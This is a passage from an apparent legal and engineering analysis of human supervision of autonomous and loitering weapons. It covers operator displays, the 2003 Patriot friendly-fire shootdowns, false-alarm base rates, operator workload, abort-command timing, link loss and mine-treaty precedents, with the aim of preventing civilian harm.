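After approving an attack on a tank, an operator still has to notice if the munition starts to follow a bus instead, or if civilians walk up to the tank. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack arises only when such a problem becomes apparent, and the operator of a remote weapon can usually see it only on a screen.

No treaty lists what the operator's screen must show. The American directive calls for feedback on the system's status, but it binds a manufacturer only through a contract. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, divide a working control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and point out that sensing can fail because information is late, distorted or too coarse. An abort button lets the operator intervene, but it is of little use if the operator's information is late or wrong.

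### What the operator needs to see

During an attack, the operator needs to know the weapon's mode, which object it is following, why the software classified that object as a target, how much to trust the classification, and what has changed since approval. This list is a proposal, but each item affects whether the operator can verify the target or notice a reason to stop.

| Information | What the operator should see live | What the record should keep |
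|---|---|---|
| Mode | The current mode and what the weapon will do next without further input | Every change of mode, its time and its cause |
| Object | A marker on the live picture, beside the picture that the operator approved | Images from selection, approval and the last seconds |
| Reason | The features that matched, and any checks that failed or never took place | Sensor readings, target profile and software version |
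| Certainty | How often similar alarms have been right in similar conditions, and how long the label has stayed the same | The software's score throughout, and the threshold it used |
| Change | A warning when the tracker loses or switches its target, people approach or the picture falls behind | Each warning and the operator's response |

The reasons for a selection are the hardest of these to display. Some software applies a few written rules about speed or altitude, which a screen can list. A neural network that recognises tanks in camera images has no comparable list, because it calculates a score from thousands of pixel values. The designer can at least display the image the network used and the scores for its first and second choices. "Tank 61, tractor 34" should make an operator look again, whereas "tank" alone probably would not.

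The display should also distinguish a failed check from one that was never made. If a radar sends an aircraft an identification request and receives no reply, that is weak evidence that the aircraft is hostile. If no request was sent because nobody had loaded the necessary codes, the display should read "not asked", so that the operator does not mistake the lack of a reply for evidence.

Showing everything at once would make the warnings hard to notice. The weapon's mode and any change since approval need a fixed place on the screen, while the reasons for choosing a target can appear when the operator selects that target.

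### Live displays and records

During an attack, a live display helps fulfil the duties to take constant care, verify the target and, if necessary, cancel or suspend the attack. A record comes too late to protect anyone from the attack it documents, but it helps the state ensure respect for IHL in later ones. It would also meet the American policy that relevant staff can audit the technology, and Saxon's proposed duty to record commanders' decisions would depend on it.

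The two need different data. Suppose a munition's camera captures a bus half a second before impact, but the picture takes 0.8 seconds to reach the operator. The camera's recording alone would suggest that the operator saw the bus and did nothing. Only a timestamped recording of the operator's screen would show that the bus did not appear there before impact.

A loitering munition destroys any onboard recorder when it explodes, so it has to transmit its log during the flight. Sending twenty four-byte status values ten times a second takes 6.4 kilobits a second, only about 0.3 per cent of a two-megabit video stream. If jamming cuts the link, the control station should record when the data stopped and not fill the gap with estimates.

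### The Tornado shot down on 23 March 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and its main contractor is Raytheon. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He considered the mode unsuitable for the lower and more crowded airspace that Patriot defends, and the Army initially told units not to use it. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles led the Army to trust it.

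At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing its two crew members. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, was coming directly at them. They queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

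The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The board listed several contributory causes, and most of them concerned what the crew could see or had learned to look for:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just those that Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them.
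- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit gave its crew no warning.
- The battery could send encrypted queries, but did not have the codes for a simpler type of query that all coalition aircraft used. (A transponder without power might not have answered that either.)
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
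- Training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The missing reply was also weaker confirmation than it seemed, because Patriot's software already used the absence of a reply as one criterion for classifying an object as a hostile missile. An operator who saw the missile symbol and then became more confident on seeing "no reply" would have counted the same evidence twice.

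The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. A display showing how long the label had been in place would have given the crew a reason to wait. The board says they had about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but the difference matters for design because a minute might have been enough for a radio call to the neighbouring battery, while ten seconds would not have been.

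### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to US Central Command, as reported in Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*, the pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar without injuring anyone. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, says the attackers believed the battery was an enemy's. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot probably knew a ground radar was tracking him but perhaps not whose it was. If so, the cockpit warning was correct but didn't identify the radar as friendly, which would have shown him that the lock was a mistake.

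After the loss of the Tornado, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing, but the software stayed in automatic mode. Hawley writes that on 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters wanted to be prepared and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile but detected an American F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

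The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a somewhat different official finding, that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. If Hawley is right, better identification of aircraft would not have helped, because the track on the screen did not come from an aircraft. The crew would have needed a sign that the track might be an artefact of interference, such as the fact that no other radar had detected it.

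The standby arrangement was a sensible precaution, but it was also dangerous because the meaning of "ready" depended on a mode that someone had set elsewhere. A message beside the control such as "automatic mode: making this launcher ready will fire at track 14" would have removed the ambiguity. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not ended the engagement after launch. Hawley objected that the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do.

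### Remedies after the war

| Problem | Remedy | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for hostile missiles were too broad | Fit them to the threats in the region | The manufacturer makes them adjustable; the armed forces set them |
| A transponder failed unnoticed | Check it after every take-off and warn the aircrew of every type of failure | The air force and the aircraft's manufacturer |
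| Batteries lacked the wider air picture | Better data links, and a larger command post where more people can assess a track | The armed forces and several manufacturers |
| The system could fire without a person's explicit consent | A "Weapon Safe" setting that requires consent for each engagement | The manufacturer |
| Crews had practised drills rather than judgement | Longer training with confusing and unexpected cases | The armed forces, with simulators from the manufacturer |

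The Air Force reacted faster and more drastically by barring Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight, Hawley says. Weapon Safe came later and was a better solution, because operators could leave the launchers ready and still decide on each engagement. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, calls Weapon Safe a step back from fully automated operation. It turned Patriot from a supervised autonomous weapon back into one that needs an attack command.

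The Defense Science Board likewise wanted changes to software, displays and training to give operators more control. But it accepted that a largely automatic system would be needed under heavy missile attack, and Patriot did engage all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The case for the automatic mode was strong under heavy attack, which the crews of 2003 did not face.

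People knew about this weakness before the errors of 2003. Hawley's 2007 report describes a series of operational tests in which Patriot's software had misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and operators' training did not cover it. CBS-11 reported that a battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and that nobody had shared this information. Errors like those of 2003 appeared again when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006. A manufacturer that learns of such errors in a test can warn operators about them in the manual and on the display long before it can correct the software.

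### Rare targets and false alarms

In the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and American Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target. The Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft. These two errors made up 18 per cent of the units' 11 engagements, although they amounted to only one for every 20,500 sorties.

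Both figures are correct, and an invented example shows why they differ so much. Suppose a radar follows 10,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. Its software catches 99 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore raises about 10 correct alarms and, from the other 9,990 tracks, about 100 false ones. Only about 9 per cent of the 110 alarms the operator sees are for hostile tracks.

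In general, if *p* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *h* the share of hostile tracks that the software catches, and *f* the share of other tracks that it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is correct is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the same software, this chance depends heavily on how common the targets are:

| Hostile tracks among 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
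|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |

A manufacturer that tests its software on equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles gets the result in the last row. If its display then shows "99 per cent" next to each alarm, an operator monitoring a town with ten tanks and 10,000 other vehicles will trust alarms that are wrong ten times out of eleven. The display should use an estimate of how common targets are in the area. If nobody has one, it should show no percentage. In Iraq, the estimate for hostile aircraft was simple because no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times.

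Raising the software's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more targets. If a stricter setting catches 90 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest, then among 10 hostile tracks and about 10,000 others it gives nine correct alarms and about ten false ones, and misses one hostile track. Missing one tank is usually acceptable for a loitering munition. Missing one missile may not be acceptable for a battery protecting a barracks, and the state should make that choice.

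A second check can remove more false alarms if it is independent of the first. Suppose the 100 wrongly flagged tracks are friendly aircraft and 95 per cent of their transponders answer a query. About five false alarms then remain alongside the ten correct ones. But if the software has already used the missing reply to raise the alarm, as Patriot's did, querying the transponders again removes almost no false alarms.

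### How long people stay alert

Monitoring for rare events is hard because usually nothing happens. In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school, described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded from decades of research on automation and his own observation of Patriot crews that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. They lose alertness over long uneventful periods and need time to understand the situation when something does go wrong. He does not estimate how many minutes attention lasts, but he calls it unrealistic to expect people to sustain a high level of it.

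A manufacturer therefore has to measure operators' attention to its own display over a full shift. Planted errors work here too, for example when the tester makes the tracker jump to another vehicle and times the operator's response. But a fault every ten minutes keeps operators alert, so the test will overstate how well they would respond on a watch in which faults occur once a month. A better trial plants one fault at an unpredictable time in each shift. This is closer to the real task, but it is slow and expensive because 60 shifts give only 60 measurements.

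A display can also mislead alert operators about whether its systems are working. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the system tagged the two jets "unknown" and that the ship's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks and had been down for about three hours that evening. The identification system also had faults, and investigators partly blamed a "false belief" that both were working properly. Task & Purpose adds that physiological and psychological factors may have reduced the watch team's ability to understand what was happening. A display could at least show "data link degraded" beside every label that depends on the link.

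Although people are very bad at monitoring, Hawley rejects both full automation and no automation, because current automation still needs a human supervisor at critical moments. His evidence implies that the supervisor should have something to do. An operator who has to compare two pictures before each attack is more likely to understand the situation than one who waits all night for a red light.

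### How many weapons one person can watch

Patriot's two operators already had a lot to monitor. The Army told UPI (2003) that the system could handle 90 to 125 tracks at once. An operator checking 125 tracks once a minute would have less than half a second for each. A Raytheon vice president told the Los Angeles Times that in busy periods both operators in a battery used exactly the same display and confirmed targets together, so the second operator had no separate source of information. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training mainly on ballistic missiles had let crews' skills in following other air traffic atrophy.

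Swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their movements, give operators more drones to monitor, and the number is less stable. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their mental workload. Changes of two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight or more, people did worse than with a swarm that had stayed the same size, and when it shrank by that much they did better. Several people described a reduction as a relief, but after a small reduction the workload ratings were usually at least as high as for a swarm that had stayed at the smaller size.

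The participants were members of the public, recruited online, who watched coloured dots for a few seconds, so the experiment cannot give a safe number of munitions. Hunt and colleagues say that no universal number exists, because the number depends on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. They predicted that larger jumps would shift the workload ratings further, but the ratings moved back towards normal, which they explain as a mental reset. The fall in accuracy is the more useful result. If six munitions join an operator's group of eight, the interface might add them two at a time and prevent them from requesting an attack until the operator has looked at all of them.

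In a four-year American project, commanders supervised much larger numbers of drones and ground robots, which gathered information among buildings. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied these commanders in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* According to Oregon State University, each commander in the final exercise, which involved more than 100 vehicles, chose a ready-made plan, called a "play", and left the details to the robots. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that commanders' estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions.

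A few minutes of operator overload are tolerable when a robot can go back and take another picture, but a munition's 12-second dive leaves no time to recover. The project supports the claim that one person can direct 100 robots through a mission, but it did not test whether that person could assess 100 targets.

The limit for attacks is easier to calculate. Suppose each munition needs a decision every ten minutes and each decision takes 25 seconds. With 12 munitions, the operator is busy half the time, and if requests arrive at random, about half of them arrive while an earlier one is still open. With 24, the operator has no spare time. With 100, the decisions due every ten minutes would take almost 42 minutes. These figures exclude the time spent watching attacks after approval, and one person can properly watch only one dive at a time.

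A manufacturer can therefore limit the number of simultaneous attacks instead of the number of munitions in the air, and the remaining munitions can circle until the operator is free. If the swarm reassigns a target because a munition has failed, the screen should show which munition now has the target. The operator should then approve the attack again, because the new munition may arrive later and from another side. Summary views such as heat maps can reduce workload, but the duty to verify applies to each target, so the operator must be able to open the individual picture of each target from the map.

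### Signs that monitoring exists only on paper

American air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", which, Hawley says, nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He adds that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. A reviewer who wants to know whether that has happened can look for the following signs:

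- Operators cannot name the current mode or predict what the next control will do. Pausing an exercise at random moments and asking them is a cheap test.
- Everything on the screen comes from the sensor and software that classified the target, so operators have nothing against which to check it.
- A disconnected sensor leaves the display looking normal.
- The manufacturer's test reports contain misclassifications that do not appear in the training course.
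- The number of weapons per operator comes from a staffing plan, and nobody has tried it for a full shift.
- Crews qualify by completing drills, without ever facing a confident but wrong classification.
- The log shows that an operator was present but not what was on the screen.
- The attack is over before trained operators can recognise a mistake and respond.

The last of these is decisive on its own. If operators need 15 seconds to notice that the tracker has switched vehicles and the dive takes 12, a clearer warning may shorten the time they need. Until a trial shows that it does, commanders should plan each attack as though nobody can correct it after the dive begins.

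## The abort command

An abort command cancels or suspends an attack that is under way. It has to take effect before the munition hits, and what the munition does next has to be less dangerous than the attack. The operator decides whether to abort, but meeting these conditions depends largely on the manufacturer.

### From the duty to cancel to a duty of design

Article 57(2)(b) requires people to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. The article does not mention equipment, but the ICRC argues in its 2025 position paper on autonomous weapons that this duty affects how weapons must be designed. In its view, a commander's advance instructions are not a sufficient precaution, because the duty to cancel continues after the attack has begun. Users therefore need up-to-date information during the attack, as far as feasible, and a way to act on it. The ICRC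 concludes that autonomous weapons "need to be designed" so that a person can monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. It adds that a weapon that does not allow this must have an effective mechanism to destroy or disable itself, and a back-up feature that makes it stop working as a weapon when it no longer serves its military purpose.

No treaty in force contains this requirement. The ICRC derives it from the rules on precautions and wants states to put a slightly weaker version into a new treaty, under which users would have to be able to intervene "to the maximum extent feasible". The UN draft of December 2025 was weaker still, because a self-destruct timer alone would have satisfied its clause on deactivation. The ICRC was still urging states to act in its statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), three days before the Review Conference ended.

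The duty to cancel applies to every attack, so the reasoning behind the recommendation also applies to a munition locked on to a tank that the operator has picked, even though the recommendation itself would not. That duty may matter even more for the locked-on munition, because its operator is watching a live picture and is more likely to notice a reason to stop.

The ICRC adds that technical features, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. An army that buys munitions with an abort command still needs a trained person watching the screen and must choose a suitable time and place for the attack. But when a commander has several weapons to choose from, the ICRC thinks the law may require using the one that a person can stop.

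Current practice partly supports this position. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now have a human supervisor who can intervene. Its examples are the close-in guns on ships and active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles approaching a vehicle. But the crew of such a weapon is usually right next to it, and stopping a gun on their own deck is much easier than recalling a munition from 20 kilometres away. These examples are therefore weak evidence of what is feasible for loitering munitions.

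### Lawful weapons that nobody can recall

Armies lawfully fire artillery shells every day, although nobody can recall a shell once it is fired. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) point out in *Out of the Loop* that "fire and forget" missiles are also commonplace. The pilot identifies a target, the missile locks on to it, and the rest of the attack takes place without human involvement.

Schmitt and Thurnher judge feasibility by what is reasonable. An attacker has to accept more risk to spare civilians only if a reasonable attacker in the same position would. For example, if an operator could keep the abort command available only by staying within range of enemy artillery, the law would not necessarily require the operator to stay.

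Schmitt and Thurnher also hold that a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm, unless the human-controlled weapon would lower the chance of success or put its operator at significant risk. Like the ICRC, they therefore expect the commander to compare the available weapons. They disagree with the ICRC mainly about weapons that do not allow intervention. The ICRC would require these weapons to have a substitute for an abort command, such as self-destruction, whereas on Schmitt and Thurnher's approach the lack of an abort command is one disadvantage to weigh against others.

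The comparison with a shell is less convincing the longer a weapon stays in the air. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the risk of results the commander did not anticipate grows with the time since a person last gave an autonomous weapon its instructions. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, so little can change. Schmitt and Thurnher also mention an American cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which could fly for about four hours at 800 kilometres an hour. A loitering munition that circles over a village for 40 minutes is more like the cruise missile, although its final dive is more like the shell.

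Bruun and colleagues found that states disagree about how far in advance the user of an autonomous weapon can take the necessary precautions. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target continues until the weapon has identified the actual person or object, so a user cannot fully meet that duty when activating the weapon. If Sari is right, a munition in search mode needs a way for either a person or a built-in check to stop an attack after activation.

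A munition is not unlawful merely because it lacks an abort command. However, a commander can lawfully use it in fewer situations, and the manufacturer should state this clearly in the manual.

### Weapons that people can call off in flight

Some munitions, such as the Switchblade 600 and the Harop, already accept an abort command in flight. Others can at least change course, as when a pilot over Yugoslavia in 1999 steered a released weapon away from a church.

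The person guiding a laser-guided bomb can also divert it after release. They point a laser at the target, and the bomb steers towards the reflected spot. If a bus arrives, they can move the spot to an empty field, and the bomb follows it as far as its fins allow. A bomb without an engine can't circle, so it will land somewhere nearby. If cloud hides the spot, nobody can steer the bomb away.

If the time left before impact is halved, a bomb can move its point of impact only a quarter as far. A bomb that can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared can move that point by 160 metres in eight seconds, 40 metres in four and 10 metres in two. Diverting the bomb two seconds before impact would probably not save the bus.

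Buyers also need to know in which modes an abort works, and a manufacturer's public statements may not make this clear. *Loitering munitions legal rules for autonomy in weapon systems* (2023), a post on the ICRC's blog, compares accounts of the Kargu-2, a munition made by the Turkish company STM. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it a year earlier, apparently to attack militias without human supervision. STM replied that the operator fully performs the munition's missions. Before the report, however, the company had advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes". The specification should therefore list every mode and say for each whether the abort works and until when.

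### How long an abort takes

The time an abort takes is the sum of several delays. In this example, which uses invented figures, a munition is diving at 50 metres a second when a group of people walks up to the tank.

| Step | Seconds | Metres flown |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the operator | 0.5 | 25 |
| The operator recognises the problem and decides | 4 | 200 |
| The command reaches the munition | 0.5 | 25 |
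| The munition turns far enough away | 3 | 150 |
| Total | 8 | 400 |

If the people come into view when the munition is less than 400 metres from the tank, the operator can't stop the attack in time.

The limit is farther out if the link fails before impact, for example because hills block the signal when the munition is low. If the link fails for the last 500 metres, the command has to arrive before the munition reaches that point. The picture, the decision and the transmission take five seconds, in which the munition flies 250 metres, so the change must be visible when the munition is still 750 metres away. The turn does not add to this distance, because the munition can complete it without a link in the remaining 500 metres.

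In general, let *v* be the speed of the dive, *p* the delay of the picture, *h* the time the operator needs, *s* the delay of the command, *m* the time for the manoeuvre and *L* the distance over which there is no link. The last useful distance is then

*v*(*p* + *h* + *s*) + the larger of *L* and *vm*.

| Change to the example | Last useful moment before impact | Last useful distance |
|---|---|---|
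| None | 8 seconds | 400 m |
| The operator needs 9 seconds to decide | 13 seconds | 650 m |
| The munition dives at 80 metres a second | 8 seconds | 640 m |
| The link fails for the last 500 metres | 15 seconds | 750 m |
| The link fails for the last 500 metres and the operator needs 9 seconds | 20 seconds | 1,000 m |

The operator's four-second response time is the least certain of these figures. If half of trained operators take longer than that, half will fail to stop the attack when a problem appears at exactly 400 metres. A manufacturer should use the time within which, say, 95 per cent of operators respond. It should measure that time using its own display and operators who do not know that a problem is coming.

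The operator also has to see the problem at that distance. At 750 metres, the 10-degree camera from the earlier example shows about 130 metres of ground, and a person is only two or three pixels wide. Vehicles are easier to recognise, but they can start outside the picture. When the munition is 15 seconds from impact, a bus that will reach the tank at the same moment, travelling at 10 metres a second, is still 150 metres away, while the picture extends only 65 metres to each side of the tank. If the bus approaches from the side, it stays outside the picture throughout the dive, because the area in view shrinks as the munition descends. The camera would need a field of view of about 23 degrees to show the bus at the edge of the picture. A second drone with a wider view might help the operator more than a faster radio.

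The controls add some delay that is easy to remove. An attack command should require deliberate steps because a mistaken attack can kill people. After a mistaken abort, the munition usually only has to fly another circuit, so one press should be enough, with no confirmation prompt. The display should distinguish "abort sent" from "munition turning away". If the link has a delay of half a second in each direction, "munition turning away" will take at least a second to appear, and the control station can repeat the command in the meantime.

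The abort control should also work for anyone watching the attack on behalf of the unit. Under the British interpretation, the duty to cancel an attack binds only people who have the authority and the means to cancel it. If the control accepts only the commander's credentials, an operator who sees the bus has neither the authority nor the means. A commander who fears unnecessary aborts can address them by training operators and reviewing the log.

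### What the munition does after an abort

After an abort, an explosive munition is still in the air and has to go somewhere. Every option leaves some risk.

| Option | Advantage | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | The operator can look again and perhaps resume the attack | The battery runs down, and the munition then still has to come down somewhere |
| Divert to another place | It works even if little battery is left | People may have moved there since anyone last checked |
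| Land | The unit may be able to recover the munition | Civilians or enemy soldiers may find it first |
| Self-destruct in the air | No complete warhead remains on the ground | Fragments fall on whoever is below |
| Disarm the warhead and hit the ground | It takes less time than turning away | The impact can still kill, and an unexploded warhead may remain |

Circling is usually the best first choice, provided that the munition disarms its warhead while it waits and has enough battery for whatever follows. If the nearest suitable place to come down is 3 kilometres away and the munition cruises at 30 metres a second, it needs at least 100 seconds of flight in reserve. If it will begin its attack with only 30 seconds of battery left, the display should warn the operator before the dive that circling is no longer possible.

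Diversion needs preparation, such as marking an empty field before launch, but farm workers may have arrived there 40 minutes later. The duty to take constant care continues after the abort, so someone should also check the diversion site, if the link and time allow. Self-destruction may be better than diversion at a safe height over open land, but worse over a crowded street.

Disarming the warhead can be useful when there is no time to turn. If disarming takes 0.2 seconds instead of the three seconds for the turn, the whole abort takes 5.2 seconds, and the munition travels 260 metres in that time instead of 400. It may still strike the bus, which could kill one or two people, but an explosion could kill everybody on board. The abort control could therefore disarm the warhead and begin the turn immediately, so that the operator doesn't have to choose.

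Resuming an attack after an abort requires a new attack command, because the operator stopped for a reason and the earlier approval was based on information that is now out of date. A "recommit" control that restores the old approval would save a few seconds but skip the check of whether, for example, people near the target have left. The control should show current information and ask the operator to approve the target again.

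### When the link fails

If the link fails before the operator has commanded an attack, the munition must not attack, since otherwise it would be selecting its own target. A failure after the command is a harder case, because the munition can either stop or finish the attack that the operator approved. The 2012 American rule on lost links would have allowed either, because it prohibited only attacks on targets that nobody had selected.

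Stopping the attack guards against the possibility that something has changed at the target. But it lets the tank escape, perhaps to fire on the operator's own unit, and sends the munition to a place that nobody can check. If the munition finishes the attack, the tank is more likely to be destroyed, but nobody can call it off if a bus arrives.

The added risk of finishing an attack without a link depends on when the link fails. In the example where an abort takes eight seconds, a failure four seconds before impact makes no difference to a problem that appears afterwards, because the operator could not have aborted in time anyway. The munition should still obey an abort command that was already on its way if it arrives. A failure 40 seconds before impact is much more serious, because a bus can travel 400 metres in that time and a person on foot about 60. The munition should normally stop the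 attack near a busy road, but finishing may be justified if the target is an isolated tank in an empty field.

The operator or commander has to make that judgement beforehand, because the munition can't. A setting could offer "stop" and "finish", with "stop" as the default, and the screen could show the current choice beside the attack control. An operator who selects "finish" also approves the risk of an attack that nobody can cancel. The setting could also allow finishing only if the link fails within a chosen time before impact, such as ten seconds.

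An instruction to "finish" an attack must still have limits. Schmitt and Thurnher describe programmed limits as "shut-down criteria", at which an autonomous weapon disengages or asks a person for guidance. Similar limits can apply here. Once the approval lapses, for instance because the tracker has lost the tank, a munition without a link has to disengage because it can't ask for guidance. These automatic stops protect against an attack on the wrong vehicle, but they don't protect people standing beside the right one unless the software can also recognise them.

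The manufacturer also has to define when a link counts as lost. Radio links drop out for fractions of a second, and a munition that broke off its attack each time would rarely complete one. Waiting two seconds avoids this, but a munition diving at 50 metres a second travels 100 metres in that time. The operator should see at once that the picture has stopped, even if the munition is still waiting.

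### Jamming in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam drones so extensively that operators often lose the link before impact. A manufacturer could therefore object that a constant link is unrealistic, and that an army would have little use for a munition that aborts its attack whenever it is jammed. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly wrote in 2013 that unmanned systems tied to an operator cannot operate once the link breaks.

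The objection is a good reason to let a munition finish an attack on a target that a person has examined and approved, but not to let it look for another target. Without a reliable link, the software is no better at judging whether the next vehicle is a lawful target or whether attacking it would be proportionate.

An abort command is useful even over an unreliable link. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 attacks, something changes while the operator still has time to stop the strike. If the link holds in 60 per cent of cases, a working abort could prevent about 30 of those strikes. The true number might be higher or lower, depending on where jamming is heaviest. If that is along the front, where few civilians remain, the link will hold more often near towns. If armies jam most heavily around headquarters in those towns, the abort will fail more often near civilians.

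Schmitt and Thurnher advise commanders who expect jamming to treat launch as probably the last chance for human judgement. This makes the check before launch more important. A commander who doubts that the abort command will work should choose the target, time and surroundings as though the munition had no abort command. In a crowded area, that may mean using another weapon or waiting. If the abort command would probably work, the commander can take it into account, but it does not replace other precautions.

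Feasibility also depends on the circumstances of each attack. A munition designed for Ukraine may remain in service for 20 years, and its buyer may use it in a later war with little jamming. If the manufacturer leaves out the abort command because it often fails in Ukraine, the buyer will lack a precaution that would have been feasible in the later war.

### Mines as a precedent

States have long required some weapons to become harmless when nobody controls them. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. Torpedoes of that time resembled munitions without a link, because someone aimed them at a chosen ship and could not call them back. The treaty allowed them but prohibited any that remained dangerous after missing their mark,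 when they could endanger other ships.

The Convention is weak as binding law because it applies only if every party to the war has joined it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the Convention's history, it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, and it does not cover modern mines that detonate without contact. The article still concludes that the Convention has influenced customary law on sea mines.

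Amended Protocol II of 1996, which covers mines on land, is more precise. The United Nations' status record, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, dates its entry into force to December 1998 and lists 107 parties. The protocol's text, reprinted in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), distinguishes between ways of making a mine harmless. Self-destruction destroys the mine, and self-neutralisation makes it inoperable. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, permanently runs out.

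For anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery, the Protocol sets two limits:

- No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- With the back-up deactivation included, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could therefore remain after a month, but only ten after four months. If the first mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up has to disable 99 per cent of the remaining mines.

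Soldiers who lay anti-personnel mines by hand don't need these mechanisms if they fence and watch the area and clear the mines before leaving. The ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons offers a similar choice between human supervision and a mechanism in the weapon. The Protocol excuses a party from fencing and clearing while enemy action has forced it to give up control of the area, but this exception doesn't cover anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance. A loitering munition is more like those mines, since it comes down where its user can't put up a fence, so the exception seems a poor precedent for jamming.

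For other mines delivered from a distance, such as anti-vehicle mines, the Protocol requires a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible". The ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons reuses most of this wording but applies the feasibility limit to the duty to allow human intervention instead. If intervention is not feasible, the weapon must have the mechanism without exception.

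The history of mines is also a warning against relying too much on such mechanisms. In 1997, a year after states agreed on the Protocol's limits, most of them decided that restricting anti-personnel mines was not enough and adopted a treaty banning them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions still uses self-destruction, but only as one of several conditions for exempting a weapon from its ban. The weapon must have fewer than ten submunitions, and each must be able to detect and engage a single target object and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

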